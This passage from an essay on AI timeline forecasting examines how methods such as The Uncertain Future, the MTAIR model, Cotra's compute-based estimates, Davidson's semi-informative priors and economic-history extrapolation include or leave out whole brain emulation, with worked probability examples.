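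Emulation research could also make de novo AI arrive sooner, which is the worry behind *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. The effect might be tiny at current levels of spending. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that investing $100 million in emulation would make AI arrive only about a day sooner. The estimate is rough, and a discovery about how the brain learns could speed up AI by much more than its share of the budget would suggest.

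I expect shared causes to matter most in practice, so the independence formula probably overestimates the effect of including emulations unless a halt to AI is fairly likely.

### The Uncertain Future

In *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) introduced The Uncertain Future, an early forecasting website that asked visitors about the two technologies separately and turned their answers into a probability of human-level AI for each year up to 2070. They thought futurists were too fond of single, vivid stories. Splitting a forecast into parts, they thought, would make people consider less obvious possibilities and help those who disagreed about AI find out which part they disagreed about.

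The Uncertain Future website distinguished "neuromorphic" AI from every other kind. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines neuromorphic AI as a software model of the human brain detailed enough to reproduce general intelligence, which is close to a generic emulation. Elsewhere, the word often refers to AI that borrows a few ideas from the brain.

*A5 Math* describes a website that calculated the chance of AI through brain emulation by multiplying three probabilities chosen by visitors: that AI is possible in principle, that the best-funded project could afford enough computing power, and that neuroscientists knew enough about the brain. A visitor who entered 90%, 80% and 50% for 2040 would get 36%. Visitors could also load ready-made curves based on published opinions. For the neuroscience probability, the curve based on the futurist Ray Kurzweil had a median of 2029, while one based on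 a sceptical article by Horgan had a median in the 2260s.

For other AI, visitors chose a single curve directly. The website then combined the two chances with the independence formula, which *A6 Math* gives as their sum minus their product. If the same visitor put the chance of other AI by 2040 at 30%, the inclusive chance would be 0.36 + 0.30 − 0.108, or about 55%.

The Uncertain Future acknowledges that treating a visitor's answers as independent is a simplification. It notes that technology in general might progress faster or slower than the visitor expects, which would affect every answer at once. It also notes that if a working brain emulation has to include every neuron, it will need both better scans and more powerful computers.

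Correlation between the technologies emulation requires raises its chance of success, but correlation between emulation and other transformative AI lowers the chance that at least one arrives. Emulation needs both hardware and neuroscience, so if each has a 50% chance, emulation has a 25% chance when they are independent and a 50% chance when they always succeed or fail together. An inclusive forecast needs only emulation or other transformative AI, so if each has a 50% chance, the inclusive chance is 75% when they are independent and 50% when they always succeed or fail together.

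According to the documentation, the formula uses a visitor's answer about whether AI is possible in principle to reduce the chance of AI through brain emulation, but not the chance of other types of AI. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that AI is impossible could therefore end up with a 90% chance of AI by 2070, unless she also accounts for that doubt when she chooses the curve for other types of AI.

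*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a more elaborate model that includes emulation as one of seven routes to high-level machine intelligence. The routes share one projection of computing power, so slow hardware progress delays them all. The model then takes the date of whichever route succeeds first.

Taking the earliest of several estimates tends to make the combined date too early, as the project's researchers acknowledge. If a forecaster makes a separate mistake about each route, the route that seems to arrive first is often one she was too optimistic about. When a single route needs several things at once, its date tends to be too late, because the requirement that seems to come last is often one she was too pessimistic about. The researchers don't know which bias is larger.

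### What other forecasting methods leave out

Most forecasters have never assigned a probability to emulations, so whether their forecasts include them depends on the method used. Cotra's method, for example, estimates when somebody could afford to train one very large model. According to Epoch AI, she used the human brain to estimate how much computation the training would take. Her lowest estimate, about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and the age of 32. Her highest, about 10<sup>41</sup>, covers the whole evolution of animals with neurons.

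These calculations use the brain only as a point of comparison. They do not include the price of microscopes or the difficulty of measuring synapses, so a breakthrough in brain scanning would not change the forecast.

In 2020, Cotra's method put the chance of transformative AI at 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Epoch AI describes the date for training a single giant model as a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI, since there might be quicker ways to build it. Cotra thought her probabilities for the distant future were too low because researchers would probably have found other methods by then. Emulation could be one of those methods, but the forecast doesn't give it a separate probability.

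Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* leaves emulations out in a different way. It ignores the details of how AI works and treats the search for AGI as a series of attempts, each with the same unknown chance of success. In one version, each year since 1956 is an attempt, and the estimated chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300. Each failure lowers the estimate slightly, so after 65 failures the chance for the next year is about 1 in 365. Over the 16 years from 2021 to 2036, this adds up to about 4%.

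The only part of that version specific to AI is the starting date, the year of the conference that founded the field. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that other versions define an attempt as a 1% increase in either the total work AI researchers have done or the computing power of the largest AI system. These versions raise the chance by 2036 to 8% and 15%, respectively. They measure progress in AI, and hiring more neuroscientists wouldn't affect them.

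Leaving out emulations could matter a great deal for a forecast as cautious as Davidson's, which gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2100. Sandberg's model gives emulation a 60% chance by 2080, counting the runs that fail. If both were right, and emulations were cheap from the start, the chance of transformative AI by 2080, counting emulations, would be at least 60%, regardless of how the two were related. The median would move from some time after 2100 to about 2072 or earlier. But Davidson deliberately ignored evidence about how close AI researchers were to success, and that evidence now points to much earlier dates. The example shows how much the method leaves out, but it is unsuitable as a forecast in 2026.

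Forecasts based on economic history implicitly include emulations. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* uses one such method alongside its seven routes. The world economy doubled perhaps six times between the first humans and the agricultural revolution, and about eight times between that and the industrial revolution. Two revolutions in 14 doublings suggest a chance of about one in seven per doubling. At 3% growth a year, the economy doubles roughly every 23 years, so the chance of another revolution is between 0.6% and 0.7% a year.

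Neither of those revolutions involved AI, and the calculation doesn't assume that the next one will. The result therefore already includes the chance that emulations cause it, and a forecaster who adds a separate probability for emulations counts them twice.
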